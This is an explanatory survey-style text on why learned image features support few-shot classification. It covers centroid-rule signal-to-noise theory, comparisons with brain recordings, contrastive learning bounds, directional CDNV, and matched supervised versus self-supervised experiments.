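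The largest fluctuations arise when the test image and its own support image happen to deviate in similar or opposite directions. For example, the support image might show a coati from the side and the test image one from the front. If viewing angle were almost all that varied, this mismatch would often put the two images far apart. When dozens of unrelated properties vary, the matches and mismatches largely cancel. Geometrically, two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles. In $D$ dimensions, the standard deviation of the squared distance from this effect is $2/\sqrt{D}$, which is 0.34 for 35 dimensions, 0.58 for 12 and 1.41 for two.

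Averaging many support images removes the same noise, so high dimension helps only in tests with few examples. It is a disadvantage for other purposes, such as dividing many familiar categories into two arbitrary groups with a flat boundary. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* describes a related theory in which the number of categories that can be divided this way falls roughly in inverse proportion to the dimension. Features that are good for storing many known categories may therefore be less good for learning new ones quickly.

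The dimension also differs from the number of features. Sorscher and colleagues show that restricting a readout to $M$ randomly chosen features divides its SNR by about $\sqrt{1 + D/M}$. With a dimension of 35 and 200 features, this lowers the SNR by 8%, which would raise the five-shot error in the example from 1.0% to 1.7%. An encoder with thousands of features therefore gains little from their number alone.

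### Why the errors are lopsided

The theory predicts that the rule will often mistake images of the more widely spread category for the more compact one much more often than the reverse. An estimated centroid differs from the true one by a random error, which adds $R^2/m$ on average to its squared distance from any test image. This addition is larger for the more widely spread category, even when the test image belongs to it, so the rule favours the more compact category.

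The effect can be severe. When the rule had to distinguish prairie gentian from plumbago, another flower, with one support image each, it correctly classified 87% of the prairie gentian images but only 44% of the plumbago images, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The average for the pair, about 65%, does not show this imbalance.

The bias fades as support images are added. If the second category in the worked example is made 30% smaller in $R^2$, the predicted error with one support image rises from 10% to 31% on the larger category and falls below 1% on the smaller one. With five support images, the error on the larger category is about 2%.

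Support vector machines and nearest-neighbour classifiers produced asymmetries similar to the centroid rule's in few-shot tests. Sorscher and colleagues attribute the asymmetries to the difficulty of judging a category's variability from a few examples. They suggest that people might overcome this difficulty by assuming that a new category varies about as much as familiar ones.

Whether people make the same lopsided mistakes is still unclear. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) compares human and network confusions on the same images. The human asymmetries were weak and spread over nearly all pairs of categories, while the networks' were concentrated in fewer pairs. This was not a few-shot test, so these asymmetries may have a different cause.

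### Tests on a thousand novel categories

Sorscher and colleagues tested the theory with a ResNet-50 trained to classify the usual 1,000 ImageNet categories. From the rest of the full ImageNet collection, which has over 21,000 categories, they chose 1,000 novel ones with 500 images each, leaving out broad categories such as "mammal" and abstract ones such as "green". They ran the centroid rule on every pair of these novel categories.

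The average accuracy was 98.6% with five support images per category and 92.0% with one. These tests were two-way, so the scores are not comparable with the five-way scores above.

For comparison, the rule's five-shot accuracy was 66% on raw pixel values and 56% on the features of a ResNet-50 with random weights. The architecture alone therefore makes the task slightly harder, and almost all of the trained network's ability comes from training. Compared with pixels, the trained features gave nearly every pair of categories a higher signal, a higher dimension and a lower overlap.

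To check the formula, the researchers estimated the centroids and ellipsoids from the full set of images and compared the predicted errors with the measured ones. The two agreed closely for pairs from very easy to very hard. The estimates need hundreds of labelled images per category, so the formula is more useful for explaining a few-shot score than for replacing the measurement.

The geometry of the 1,000 known categories was similar to that of the novel ones, with only slightly higher signal and slightly lower overlaps, even though training had pushed the known categories apart directly. Networks that classified the known categories better also learned novel ones better, with a correlation of 0.92 across architectures. Training on more categories also improved the results on novel ones.

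A ResNet-50 pretrained without labels, using SimCLR, also scored highly, had a similar geometry to the supervised networks and tended to confuse the same pairs of categories. CLIP gave similar results, but its training captions may well have named many of the supposedly novel categories, so only the SimCLR result is evidence about learning from images alone.

The researchers also tried to estimate the centroids without any support images. They took word vectors, which are lists of numbers computed from how often words occur together in text, and found the rotation, shift and scaling that best mapped the vectors for the known categories' names to their image centroids. Applying the same transformation to the names of novel categories gave 93.4% accuracy, slightly higher than with one real image. The centroids estimated from names were further from the true ones than one-shot estimates were,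 but the line between the name-based centroids ran in a direction along which the categories varied less. A fairly inaccurate centroid can thus still be useful if its error does not tilt the boundary in a harmful direction.

### When the centroid rule falls short

The formula describes the centroid rule, but researchers often use other readouts. Sorscher and colleagues compared the centroid rule with a support vector machine (the max-margin rule) and a nearest-neighbour rule. On ResNet-50 features, the centroid and max-margin rules were about equally accurate up to roughly eight support images per category, and both beat the nearest-neighbour rule. With more images, the max-margin rule was more accurate than the centroid rule.

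The early tie is another effect of high dimension. In dozens of dimensions, a few support images deviate from their centroid in nearly perpendicular directions, so they contain little information about the directions in which the category varies most. The widest-margin boundary is then almost the same as the one halfway between the centroids. The tie can break when feature vectors differ in length, as in Hou and Sato's experiments.

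The number of support images that a nearest-neighbour rule needs to overtake the centroid rule grows exponentially with dimension. When the researchers kept only the $k$ directions of greatest variation in each category, the nearest-neighbour rule overtook at about $e^{k/10}$ support images, or 3 images for 10 directions and 55 for 40. This may be why earlier psychology experiments, which used artificial objects that varied in only a few ways, favoured theories in which people remember individual examples over theories in which they form an average.

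Even with many support images, the centroid rule can fail on categories that another flat boundary would separate perfectly. Suppose an encoder has two features. The points of the first category are $(1+t,\; t)$ and those of the second are $(-1+t,\; t)$, with $t$ spread evenly between −3 and 3, so the categories form two parallel slanted line segments. The first feature minus the second is always 1 in the first category and −1 in the second, so a linear probe can separate them without error.

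The centroids are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the boundary halfway between them is the vertical line where the first feature is zero. A third of each category lies on the wrong side of this line, including the point (−1, −2) from the first category. More support images cannot help, because the centroids are already exact. The errors come from the overlap term, because both strips extend partly along the line between the centroids. A max-margin rule avoids these errors by using the images closest to the boundary, but it needs enough of them to determine the slant.

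A low score from the centroid rule therefore shows only that the categories' averages are not enough to separate them, and a classifier that uses more than the averages might still succeed.

Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, tested how much of the remaining error comes from such spread. They used a close relative of the centroid rule on the 1,000 standard ImageNet categories, with centroids computed from many images. The largest DINOv3 network, which is self-supervised, reached 85.5% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 100% when they rotated each category's cloud of feature vectors at random around its own centroid. This rotation keeps the centroids and the clouds' sizes and dimensions the same, but the clouds no longer stretch towards each other's centroids.

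The same manipulation raised the accuracy of a supervised vision transformer from 85.3% to 100% and that of CLIP from 79.2% to 99.9%. So in all three kinds of pretraining, the errors that remain when the centroids are good come from the direction of the spread. The size of the spread alone explained much less. Among 89 categories with spreads of nearly equal size in the DINOv3 network, accuracy ranged from 62% to almost 100%.

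The harmful spread is towards only a few other categories. For an average category in the DINOv3 network, a single competing category was the closest one for more than half of the images, and about 14 accounted for 90%. Images of leopards, for instance, varied most towards snow leopards, jaguars and cheetahs. Some competing categories tend to appear in the same photographs, such as king crabs and plates.

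Avidan and colleagues also found that, in every model they examined, extreme deviations were more common than in a normal distribution. A theory that assumed a normal distribution overestimated accuracy until they added a correction factor for each model. This matters most when the predicted error is tiny, so the 0.02% error with exact centroids in the worked example is probably too low.

### From layer to layer, and in the brain

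Applying the formula layer by layer also shows how a network reaches its final score. Sorscher and colleagues did this for several supervised networks and found that the few-shot error fell fairly steadily from the pixels to the last layer. In the early layers, the error fell because the dimension grew enormously and the overlaps shrank, while the signal stayed roughly constant. In the last few layers, it fell because the signal rose sharply, even though the dimension fell again and the overlaps grew slightly. Kataoka and colleagues ran the same kind of test on self-supervised networks, and a later comparison covers their results.

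The theory doesn't require features to come from an artificial network, so it can also be applied to the activity of biological neurons. Sorscher and colleagues used existing recordings from macaques viewing images of 64 computer-generated objects on random backgrounds. The recordings came from V4, an intermediate stage of visual processing, and from inferotemporal (IT) cortex, a later stage that represents whole objects. The team simulated V1, the first stage.

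| Source of features | Five-shot accuracy on pairs of objects |
|---|---|
| Macaque V4 | 69% |
| Macaque IT cortex | 84% |
| AlexNet | 80% |
| ResNet-50 | 93% |

Pixels and the simulated V1 scored just above chance. The formula predicted the errors in IT cortex well, and the pattern of confusions there resembled that in the networks. The researchers expect IT cortex to do better on natural photographs, since AlexNet, an early deep network, reached 94% on novel ImageNet categories.

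The networks and the monkeys had similar accuracy but different geometry. The dimension rose and then fell through the network layers, whereas in the monkeys it fell from V1 to V4 and rose again in IT cortex. V4 also had larger overlaps than the matching network layers, but its stronger signal compensated for them.

St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2025), in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, did a similar analysis in people. Their data came from eight volunteers who had each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs in an MRI scanner. The features were the activity of voxels, small cubes of brain tissue in which the scanner measures changes in blood oxygen. A version of the formula that also includes the overlap between the two categories' own directions of variation accurately predicted the five-shot errors.

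Most of the researchers' further results come from a model that predicts brain activity from an image. The model let them remove measurement noise and test about a million pairs of ImageNet categories that the volunteers had never seen in the scanner. The absolute values depend on the model, which gave much higher SNRs than the measured activity, but the overall pattern was similar.

In human visual cortex, areas with higher few-shot accuracy tended to have a larger signal. SNR had a correlation of 0.48 with signal and −0.25 with dimension. In the first half of the networks' layers, SNR was instead correlated with dimension (0.40) and unrelated to signal. Only the networks' last layers gained accuracy as the cortex did, by increasing the signal while the dimension fell. A ResNet-50 trained with contrastive learning showed the same pattern as the supervised networks, so labels do not seem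 to cause the difference from the brain.

Unlike the macaque study, this one found no late rise in dimension. The two studies looked at different species and brain areas, and each voxel combines the activity of many neurons, which probably makes the measured dimension too low. St-Yves and colleagues do not know why networks and brains differ. One possible reason is that brain activity varies between viewings of the same image, and high-dimensional features may amplify this variation.

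They also found that two properties in the formula, signal and dimension, tend to move in opposite directions. Their averages had a correlation of −0.86 across brain areas, and the same pattern appeared in untrained networks. Much of the change between higher visual areas therefore cancelled out and barely affected accuracy.

This is also why two encoders can reach the same score in different ways. In the worked example, a category pair with dimension 12 would have the same 10% one-shot error as the pair with dimension 35 if its signal rose from 0.5 to 0.78 and its overlaps stayed the same. With five support images, the pair with the stronger signal would have a lower error, about 0.5% against 1.0%, because averaging removes much of the disadvantage of low dimension.

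## Why do features learned without labels separate categories?

A SimCLR batch of 4,096 ImageNet photographs contains about four from each category, so the contrastive loss regularly pushes apart the features of photographs showing the same breed of dog. After training, those features are still close enough together for a linear classifier to distinguish the breed from other categories.

Features learned without labels separate categories partly because images from the same category make up a small share of the negatives, so the loss does little to push them apart. That doesn't explain why the categories form, and the theory on that point is weaker. Researchers better understand the structure of the trained features. Images of a category remain widely spread, but they vary little in the directions of other categories.

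### An early proof and its main assumption

Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019) gave an early theoretical answer in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*. They assume that unlabelled images come from hidden categories, which they call latent classes. A positive pair is two images drawn independently from the same latent class. A negative is drawn from a class chosen separately at random, so it sometimes belongs to the same class as the pair. The later classification test uses the same latent classes.

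With a single negative, their loss depends on how much more similar an image $x$ is to its partner $x^+$ than to the negative $x^-$:

$$v = f(x)\cdot f(x^+) - f(x)\cdot f(x^-)$$

Here $f(x)$ stands for the features of $x$. Now replace the partner's features with the centroid of its category, and the negative's features with the centroid of the negative's category. The comparison becomes a linear classifier built from centroids. This replacement can only lower the average loss, because the loss is convex, meaning that its value at an average is never higher than the average of its values. For example, the hinge loss $\max(0, 1-v)$ is 1 at $v=0$ and 0 at $v=2$, which averages to 0.5, but at the average $v=1$ it is 0. Arora and colleagues obtain

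$$L_{\text{centroid}} \le \frac{L_{\text{contrastive}} - p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the negative shares the pair's category. These collisions add at least $p$ to the contrastive loss whatever the encoder does, which is why the formula subtracts it. With 100 equally common categories, $p$ is 0.01, and a contrastive loss of 0.1 would guarantee a classification loss of at most 0.091.

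The proof's weak point is its assumption that the two images in a pair are independent draws from a category. SimCLR's pairs are two crops of one photograph, so they share the same animal, lighting and background. Averaging the features of all of a crop's possible partners therefore gives the mean for that photograph rather than the mean for all dogs. The proof would then show only that the features can recognise individual photographs.

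The survey *Empirical Evaluation and Theoretical Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022) says that later theory has mainly tried to relax this assumption. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (2024) also objects to the assumption, but adds that it is more plausible if the hidden categories are narrow, such as one specific type of car.

In their image experiments, Arora and colleagues made the assumption hold by using CIFAR-100 labels to draw both images of a pair from the same category. With five labelled images per category, the centroid classifier reached 90.6% accuracy in two-way tests. In the full 100-way test it reached 25.0%, compared with 67.3% for features from ordinary supervised training. These results support the proof when its assumption holds, but they don't show what happens when the pairs are crops.

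Arora and colleagues also found cases where contrastive learning fails. An encoder that separates two categories perfectly but spreads each of them widely can have a higher contrastive loss than a useless encoder that maps every image to the same point. Their theory predicts that too many negatives can do harm because collisions become frequent, but according to the 2022 survey, recent methods have done better with many negatives.

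### How much do same-category negatives matter?

Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, calculate how much the loss would change if one used the labels to remove every negative in the same category as the anchor. They make no assumption about how the pairs arise.

They start from the decoupled contrastive loss, which is SimCLR's loss without the partner's term in the denominator. For one view, let $s$ be its similarity to its partner. Let $A$ be the sum of $\exp(\mathrm{sim})$ over views of other images in the same category, and $B$ the same sum over all images from other categories. The loss without labels and the version with same-category negatives deleted are

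$$\ell_{\text{decoupled}} = -\log\frac{e^s}{A+B}, \qquad \ell_{\text{deleted}} = -\log\frac{e^s}{B}$$

so they differ by exactly $\log(1 + A/B)$. Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, which means that every term in $A$ is at most $e$ and every term in $B$ is at least $1/e$. With $C$ categories of equal size, $B$ also has at least $C-1$ times as many terms as $A$. It follows that

$$0 \le \ell_{\text{decoupled}} - \ell_{\text{deleted}} \le \log\left(1 + \frac{e^2}{C-1}\right)$$

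The upper limit is about 0.60 for 10 categories, 0.07 for 100 and 0.007 for 1,000. It holds for any encoder, trained or untrained, and for any images and distortions. The factor $e^2$ covers the worst case, in which all images of a category coincide and all other images point in the opposite direction. If all the similarities were about equal, the difference would be 0.11 for 10 categories and 0.01 for 100.

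When the researchers trained SimCLR networks with the decoupled loss, the difference stayed within this limit throughout. It grew slightly during training and shrank as they included more categories.

The theorem omits the temperature $\tau$, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. Dividing the similarities by $\tau$ changes $e^2$ to $e^{2/\tau}$. For 100 categories, this raises the limit from 0.07 to 0.44 at $\tau = 0.5$ and to about 15 at $\tau = 0.1$. A limit of 15 is uninformative, because even an encoder that gave all of SimCLR's 8,190 negatives the same similarity as the partner would have a loss of only about 9. The guarantee is much weaker at the low temperatures that researchers often use.

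### Why similar losses are not enough

Luthra, Yang and Galanti caution that two losses with close values need not lead to similar features. Nor does a low loss guarantee that features separate categories, even when the loss uses labels to exclude negatives from the same category. Suppose an encoder maps all views of a photograph to one point, and places every photograph at right angles to every other. A photograph of a dog is then no closer to one of another dog than to one of a lorry, and few-shot accuracy is at chance. But with 100 categories and a temperature of 1, this encoder's loss without same-category negatives is only about 0.01 above the lowest possible value.

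The theorem also applies to every way of dividing the images into $C$ equal groups, including random ones, so it cannot explain why the features group dogs with other dogs rather than with lorries and teapots.

The encoder and the distortions probably explain the separation. A real network applies the same pattern detectors to every photograph, so it cannot place each one independently. A close crop of fur from one dog may look almost the same as a crop from another, so an encoder that brings each crop near the rest of its own photograph tends to bring the two dogs together as well. Luthra, Yang and Galanti cite a proof by Parulekar and colleagues that makes a similar idea precise. If an encoder is too limited to split a category without also separating some images from their own altered copies, the contrastive loss is lowest when the category stays whole. It is unclear how closely this describes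 a large modern network.

To see what the labels add in practice, Luthra, Yang and Galanti trained one network with the decoupled loss and another with same-category negatives deleted. They then fitted classifiers on 100 labelled images per category and tested them on new images from all categories at once:

| Image set | Centroid rule, no labels in pretraining | Centroid rule, labels used | Linear probe, no labels in pretraining | Linear probe, labels used |
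|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.3% | 95.7% | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.3% | 70.8% | 61.7% | 73.7% |
| miniImageNet | 69.0% | 79.8% | 72.9% | 81.3% |

The network trained without labels does well compared with guessing, which would get 1% right on miniImageNet. Training with labels still adds 8 to 14 percentage points of accuracy. The guaranteed limit on the difference in loss is eight times smaller on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, but the difference in accuracy is no smaller, so the limit is a poor guide to accuracy.

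The test is also easier in one way than the few-shot tests described earlier, because all the tested categories were in the pretraining data. The scores therefore show how well the features recover categories the network had already seen without labels, not whether they extend to new ones.

Luthra, Mishra and Galanti (2025), in *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, then compared the features. They trained networks from the same starting weights, on the same batches and with the same distortions. Their main measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two networks' tables of similarities between all pairs of images and scores the match from 0 to 1. After 1,000 passes through Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, the CKA between the network trained without labels and the one trained with same-category negatives deleted was 0.87, although their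 weights had drifted far apart.

The two losses differ only in a small share of the negatives, which makes the high CKA less surprising. A more demanding comparison is with a supervised contrastive loss that pulls all images of a category together, and there the CKA was just 0.043. Yet linear probes on Tiny-ImageNet scored 44.6% on features trained without labels, 45.8% with same-category negatives deleted and 48.7% with the fully supervised contrastive loss. The self-supervised and fully supervised networks were thus only about four points apart in accuracy despite having almost unrelated tables of similarities, so self-supervised features must be useful for some reason other than matching supervised ones.

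The alignment was higher with more categories and higher temperatures, as the researchers' theory predicts, but declined when training continued much longer. The researchers also prove a lower bound on the alignment, but acknowledge that it is loose and can become meaningless after the first few passes of large-scale training.

### Neural collapse and two measures of spread

To see how features can separate categories without resembling supervised ones, it helps to look at what supervised training does to them. Late in training, it often produces neural collapse, which has three main parts:

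- The features of each category shrink towards their centroid.
- The centroids lie at equal distances from their common centre and as far apart in angle as possible. Three centroids form 120° angles, like the corners of an equilateral triangle, and 100 centroids form angles slightly above 90°.
- The final layer's weights for each category point in the same direction as the category's centroid.

Galanti, György and Hutter (2022) found in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* that the collapse extends to new images and even new categories. If images of an unfamiliar category also land close together, one labelled example represents the category nearly as well as the centroid does, which would explain why supervised encoders do well in few-shot tests.

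Researchers measure how far the collapse has gone with the class-distance-normalized variance, or CDNV. In the notation used for the signal-to-noise formula, with $R_a^2$ and $R_b^2$ for the total variances of two categories and $d$ for the distance between their centroids,

$$V = \frac{R_a^2 + R_b^2}{d^2}$$

The CDNV, $V$, is zero under full neural collapse. Earlier theorists showed that the centroid rule's error on a pair of categories is at most roughly $(1 + 1/m)V$ with $m$ labelled images per category, so a small $V$ guarantees a small error.

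Self-supervised training does not encourage such a collapse, because the contrastive loss is lower when the network preserves the differences between dogs than when it maps every photograph of a dog to one point. The CDNV of the features can therefore stay large, and when it does, the old guarantee is uninformative.

The directional CDNV, $\tilde V = v_a/d^2$, counts only $v_a$, the variance of the first category along the line between the centroids, because this is the spread that can cause a mistake between the two categories. It can be much smaller than the CDNV. In the worked example for the signal-to-noise formula, the CDNV is 4, which suggests that the categories overlap heavily, but the directional CDNV is 0.02. Photographs of herons may vary a lot in pose, background and lighting, but this variation makes them harder to tell from storks only if it shifts their features towards those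 of storks.

### How directional CDNV limits the error

Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti proved in March 2026 that a small directional CDNV guarantees a small error once there are enough labelled images. For two categories of equal total variance and at least ten labelled images of each, the chance that the centroid rule assigns an image of the first to the second satisfies

$$\text{error} \le 4\tilde V + \left(\sqrt{E_1} + \sqrt{E_2} + \sqrt{E_3}\right)^2$$

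with

$$E_1 = \frac{4V^2 + V}{m}, \qquad E_2 = \frac{V}{m}, \qquad E_3 = \frac{\Theta + 2(m-1)V^2}{m^3}$$

The quantity $\Theta$ depends on the fourth power of the distances from the centroids, so it is large when many images lie far from their centroids. When the total variances differ, both parts of the bound are divided by a factor that approaches 1 as $m$ grows.

The proof looks at a margin $\Delta$, the squared distance from the test image to the wrong estimated centroid minus its squared distance to the right one. The rule makes a mistake when $\Delta$ is zero or negative. The argument then has three steps:

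1. The average of $\Delta$ is $d^2$.
2. Its variance has two uncorrelated parts. The position of the test image along the line between the centroids contributes $4d^2v_a$. Errors in the estimated centroids contribute the rest.
3. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often any random quantity can stray far from its average. Here it limits the probability that $\Delta$ falls to zero to its variance divided by $d^4$.

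Dividing $4d^2v_a$ by $d^4$ gives $4\tilde V$, which, like the overlap $O_a$ in the signal-to-noise formula, does not depend on $m$. The $E$ terms come from the centroid errors. $E_1$ covers how these errors interact with the position of the test image, $E_2$ covers their effect along the line between the centroids, and $E_3$ covers their squared lengths. The ordinary CDNV matters only in these three terms, which all disappear as $m$ grows.

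However, they can disappear slowly. In the worked example, $4\tilde V$ is only 8%, but the full guarantee exceeds 100% with ten labelled images per category, drops below 50% at about 270, and reaches 19% at 1,000. The signal-to-noise formula predicts an error of about 0.3% with ten images. The guarantee is much higher because it must hold for every possible distribution of features, including very unfavourable ones.

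### Why the factor of 4 cannot be smaller

Suppose we know both centroids exactly. The rule then misclassifies an image when its features lie more than half of $d$ from their own centroid in the direction of the other. Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided relative of Chebyshev's, gives the highest possible probability of this for a known variance:

$$\text{error} \le \frac{4\tilde V}{1 + 4\tilde V}$$

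A directional CDNV of 1/16 therefore guarantees an error of at most 20%. The variance alone cannot give a better guarantee, because some distributions reach this bound. In one example with $d = 1$, 80% of the images lie 0.125 from their centroid on the side away from the other category, and the other 20% lie 0.5 from it towards the other category, at the midpoint. The average position relative to the centroid is zero and the variance is 1/16, as required, but a fifth of the images are on the boundary, where the proof counts them as errors.

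When $\tilde V$ is very small, the denominator is almost 1 and the worst possible error is almost exactly $4\tilde V$. So any general guarantee with a factor below 4 would be false for some distribution.

Real features are unlikely to pile up on the boundary like this. If they follow a normal distribution along the line, a directional CDNV of 1/16 puts the midpoint two standard deviations from the centroid, and the error is $H(2)$, or about 2.3%. This is also what the signal-to-noise formula of Sorscher and colleagues gives for a very large support set, where the SNR equals $1/(2\sqrt{\tilde V})$. The two theories agree on the quantity that matters and differ only in what they assume about its distribution:

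| Directional CDNV | Highest possible error | Error with a normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 36% |
| 1/2 | 67% | 24% |
| 1/8 | 33% | 7.9% |
| 1/16 | 20% | 2.3% |
| 1/32 | 11% | 0.2% |

The errors in the last column are probably somewhat too low, given the extreme deviations that Avidan and colleagues found in real features.

### What happens during pretraining

Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti trained four self-supervised methods (SimCLR, VICReg, MAE and DINOv2) from scratch on miniImageNet for 1,000 passes. The directional CDNV fell from between about 1/2 and 2 to between 1/32 and 1/8. The ordinary CDNV decreased only modestly, and in some cases it rose for a while. Within categories, the variance along the line between centroids shrank quickly, while a large amount of variance remained at right angles to it.

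They saw the same pattern when they merged the 100 categories into 10 broad groups, such as birds, dogs and marine life. Luthra, Yang and Galanti had earlier found that training with the decoupled loss cut the directional CDNV by about a factor of ten but barely reduced the ordinary CDNV. Deleting same-category negatives reduced both measures substantially, which fits that network's higher accuracy.

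MAE is the most informative of the four methods because it uses neither negatives nor pairs of views, so the argument that contrastive learning approximates a supervised loss does not apply to it. The drop in directional CDNV must have a more general cause. Perhaps features that help with many different pretext tasks also tend to differ between categories, but nobody has proved why the drop happens.

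Directional CDNV explains few-shot accuracy only in a limited sense, because calculating it requires the labels and, with exact centroids, it is close to being a measure of the error itself. The measurements do show that the categories become separable without becoming compact, which the older account based on neural collapse could not have predicted.

### One set of features, many ways to sort

Much of the remaining spread may be useful for classifying the same images in other ways. Suppose an encoder represents 21 unrelated yes-or-no properties, such as whether an object is round or whether it is red, along perpendicular directions, with the same distance between the two centroids for each property. If nothing else varies, the directional CDNV is zero for every property, and a linear classifier can predict each one perfectly. But the round objects still differ in the other 20 properties,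 which gives a CDNV of 10. Neural collapse on roundness would remove this spread and so erase the other 20 properties from the representation.

Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti prove that if two labellings are independent and balanced, and the directional CDNV is small enough, the directions that separate their classes must be nearly perpendicular. For example, the labellings could be shape and colour, with half of the round objects and half of the square ones red and the rest blue. If the direction from blue to red leaned towards the direction from square to round, differences in colour would spread the round objects along the direction from square to round, which would raise the directional CDNV for shape.

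To put a number on this, suppose the red and blue round objects have centroids that differ by $g$ along the shape direction. This difference alone gives the round objects a variance of at least $g^2/4$ in that direction, so $g$ can be at most $2d_1\sqrt{\tilde V_1}$, where $d_1$ is the distance between the shape centroids and $\tilde V_1$ is the larger of the two shape categories' directional CDNVs. The same limit holds for the square objects. Averaging over both shapes and dividing by the distance $d_2$ between the colour centroids gives

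$$|\cos\theta| \le 2\,\frac{d_1}{d_2}\sqrt{\tilde V_1}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions. The same argument with shape and colour exchanged gives a second limit, and the smaller of the two applies.

With equal distances and a directional CDNV of 1/16, the angle must be at least 60°. At 1/32, the lowest level in the miniImageNet training runs, it must be at least 69°. To guarantee an angle of 84°, the directional CDNV must be as low as 1/400. The proof by itself therefore guarantees only a rough separation at realistic values.

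Researchers trained a ResNet-18 without labels on generated 64-by-64-pixel images in which colour, background style, shape and size varied independently. Before training, the network's directions for different properties overlapped considerably. During training, the median cosine between them fell close to zero, so they became nearly perpendicular. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are also nearly perpendicular, but the initial overlap shows that training produced the effect here.

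Properties in natural photographs are rarely independent. Most bananas are yellow, and most herons stand near water. The proof gives no guarantee for labels based on correlated properties like these, and an encoder could lower its pretraining loss by using one direction to represent two such properties.

### From two categories to many

Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti tested their bound on few-shot error on frozen, publicly available encoders, including self-supervised ones, CLIP and SigLIP. Each test used two randomly chosen miniImageNet categories. The bound followed the measured error closely. At moderate numbers of labelled images, it fell below the 50% error rate of random guessing, while the looser 2025 version was still above it.

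The self-supervised encoders were pretrained on ImageNet, which contains all 100 miniImageNet categories. The training runs also measured CDNV on the categories used for pretraining, though some of the images were new. So neither set of results shows that the directional CDNV stays small for novel categories. Showing that would require an experiment that leaves those categories out of pretraining.

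Two-way tests also avoid the guarantee's main weakness. For more categories, the proof adds up the error limits for all the wrong categories (a union bound). This is always valid, but it counts an image several times if it is close to several wrong centroids. With exact centroids and a directional CDNV of 1/16 for every pair, each wrong category contributes $4\tilde V$, or 25%, so the four wrong categories in a five-way test already bring the error limit to 100%. In a 100-way test, with 99 wrong categories, the directional CDNV would have to average less than about 1/400 to bring the limit below 100%. The levels measured on miniImageNet were at least twelve times higher, yet the linear probe of Luthra, Yang and Galanti got 72.9% right on its 100 categories.

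## What happens when only the training objective differs?

To find out what labels add, Kataoka and colleagues trained two copies of a small network on the same images, one with labels and one without, and tested both on categories left out of the training. With ten labelled images per category, the copy trained without labels distinguished pairs of novel categories with about 89% accuracy at its best layer, compared with about 90% for the copy trained with labels.

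Other matched experiments have found larger gaps, some favouring supervised pretraining and others favouring self-supervised pretraining. Part of the disagreement comes from design choices that often change along with the objective, especially the image augmentations and the projection head.

### A matched pair of small networks

Kataoka's two networks both used ResNet-18, an 18-layer relative of ResNet-50, as the encoder, followed by a few fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. Both trained on the 50 known categories of CIFAR-100, with the same random crops, flips, colour changes and conversions to grey. One minimised the cross-entropy loss and the other SimCLR's contrastive loss. The only other difference was the length of the final output.

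The researchers split CIFAR-100 by broad group, so all the large carnivores, including lions and tigers, were either in pretraining or in the test. They applied the nearest-centroid rule to every pair of novel categories at every layer. The SimCLR network's accuracy changed little with depth, from a best of about 89% at an early block of convolutional layers (conv2) to about 86% at the first fully connected layer (fc1). The supervised network did worse than SimCLR in the early layers but improved steadily and reached its best result, about 90%, at fc1.

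Whether labels helped therefore depends on which layers we compare. The best layers differ by one percentage point, which is too little to mean much with one trained network of each kind. At fc1 the gap is four points, so the SimCLR network makes about 40% more errors. Most researchers take features from near the end of a network, so they would conclude that labels help. They would call it a tie if they searched for the best layer, but that search needs its own labelled test images.

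In the preprint *Exploring internal representation of self-supervised networks*, Kataoka and colleagues also trained a network with SimSiam. It was less accurate overall than the SimCLR network, but the two were close in the early layers and differed mainly in the late ones. The researchers expect that SimSiam would catch up with far more training images, but they did not test this. The choice between two label-free objectives can therefore also matter, even when the images and encoder are fixed.

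### Which categories the networks confuse

Two networks with the same accuracy can make different mistakes, but the error-pattern matrices of the SimCLR and supervised networks looked broadly alike. Sorscher and colleagues got a similar result on ImageNet. Kataoka and colleagues also compared the matrices with two human standards.

The first standard was the set of broad groups that CIFAR-100 provides, such as reptiles or large carnivores. The researchers treated two categories as close if the network often confused them. A clustering procedure then merged the closest categories step by step until ten clusters remained, which matches the number of broad groups among the novel categories. To measure how well the clusters agreed with the groups, they used mutual information:

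$$I = \log_2 10 - \sum_i P(H_i)\,S_i, \qquad S_i = -\sum_j P(C_j \mid H_i)\,\log_2 P(C_j \mid H_i)$$

Here $P(H_i)$ is the share of the 50 categories in cluster $i$, and $P(C_j \mid H_i)$ is the share of that cluster's categories that belong to group $j$. The entropy $S_i$ measures how uncertain a category's group is once we know the category is in cluster $i$. If every cluster contains categories from only one group, no uncertainty remains and $I$ reaches its maximum of $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits. If $I$ is 2.32 bits, an average of one bit of uncertainty remains, the same as between two equally likely groups.

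With so few categories, this estimate is too high. Suppose we randomly assign the 50 categories to ten clusters of five. The clusters are then unrelated to the groups, so the true mutual information is zero. But the five categories in a cluster can belong to at most five of the ten groups, so each cluster seems to rule out at least half of the groups. The formula therefore gives at least 1 bit, and about 1.3 bits on average.

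Kataoka and colleagues point out the bias and use 20 untrained networks as a baseline. The SimCLR network was well above that baseline at every layer. The supervised network was close to it in the early layers and well above it in the later ones. Given the uncertainty, the researchers do not say which network matched the human groups better.

The clusters were also reasonable. The SimCLR network had a recognisable reptile cluster, which the supervised network lacked, and its less tidy clusters rarely mixed natural things with man-made ones. In the preprint, the match with human groupings weakened with depth in both the SimCLR and SimSiam networks but strengthened in the supervised one. In the journal version, only SimSiam's match drops in the late layers.

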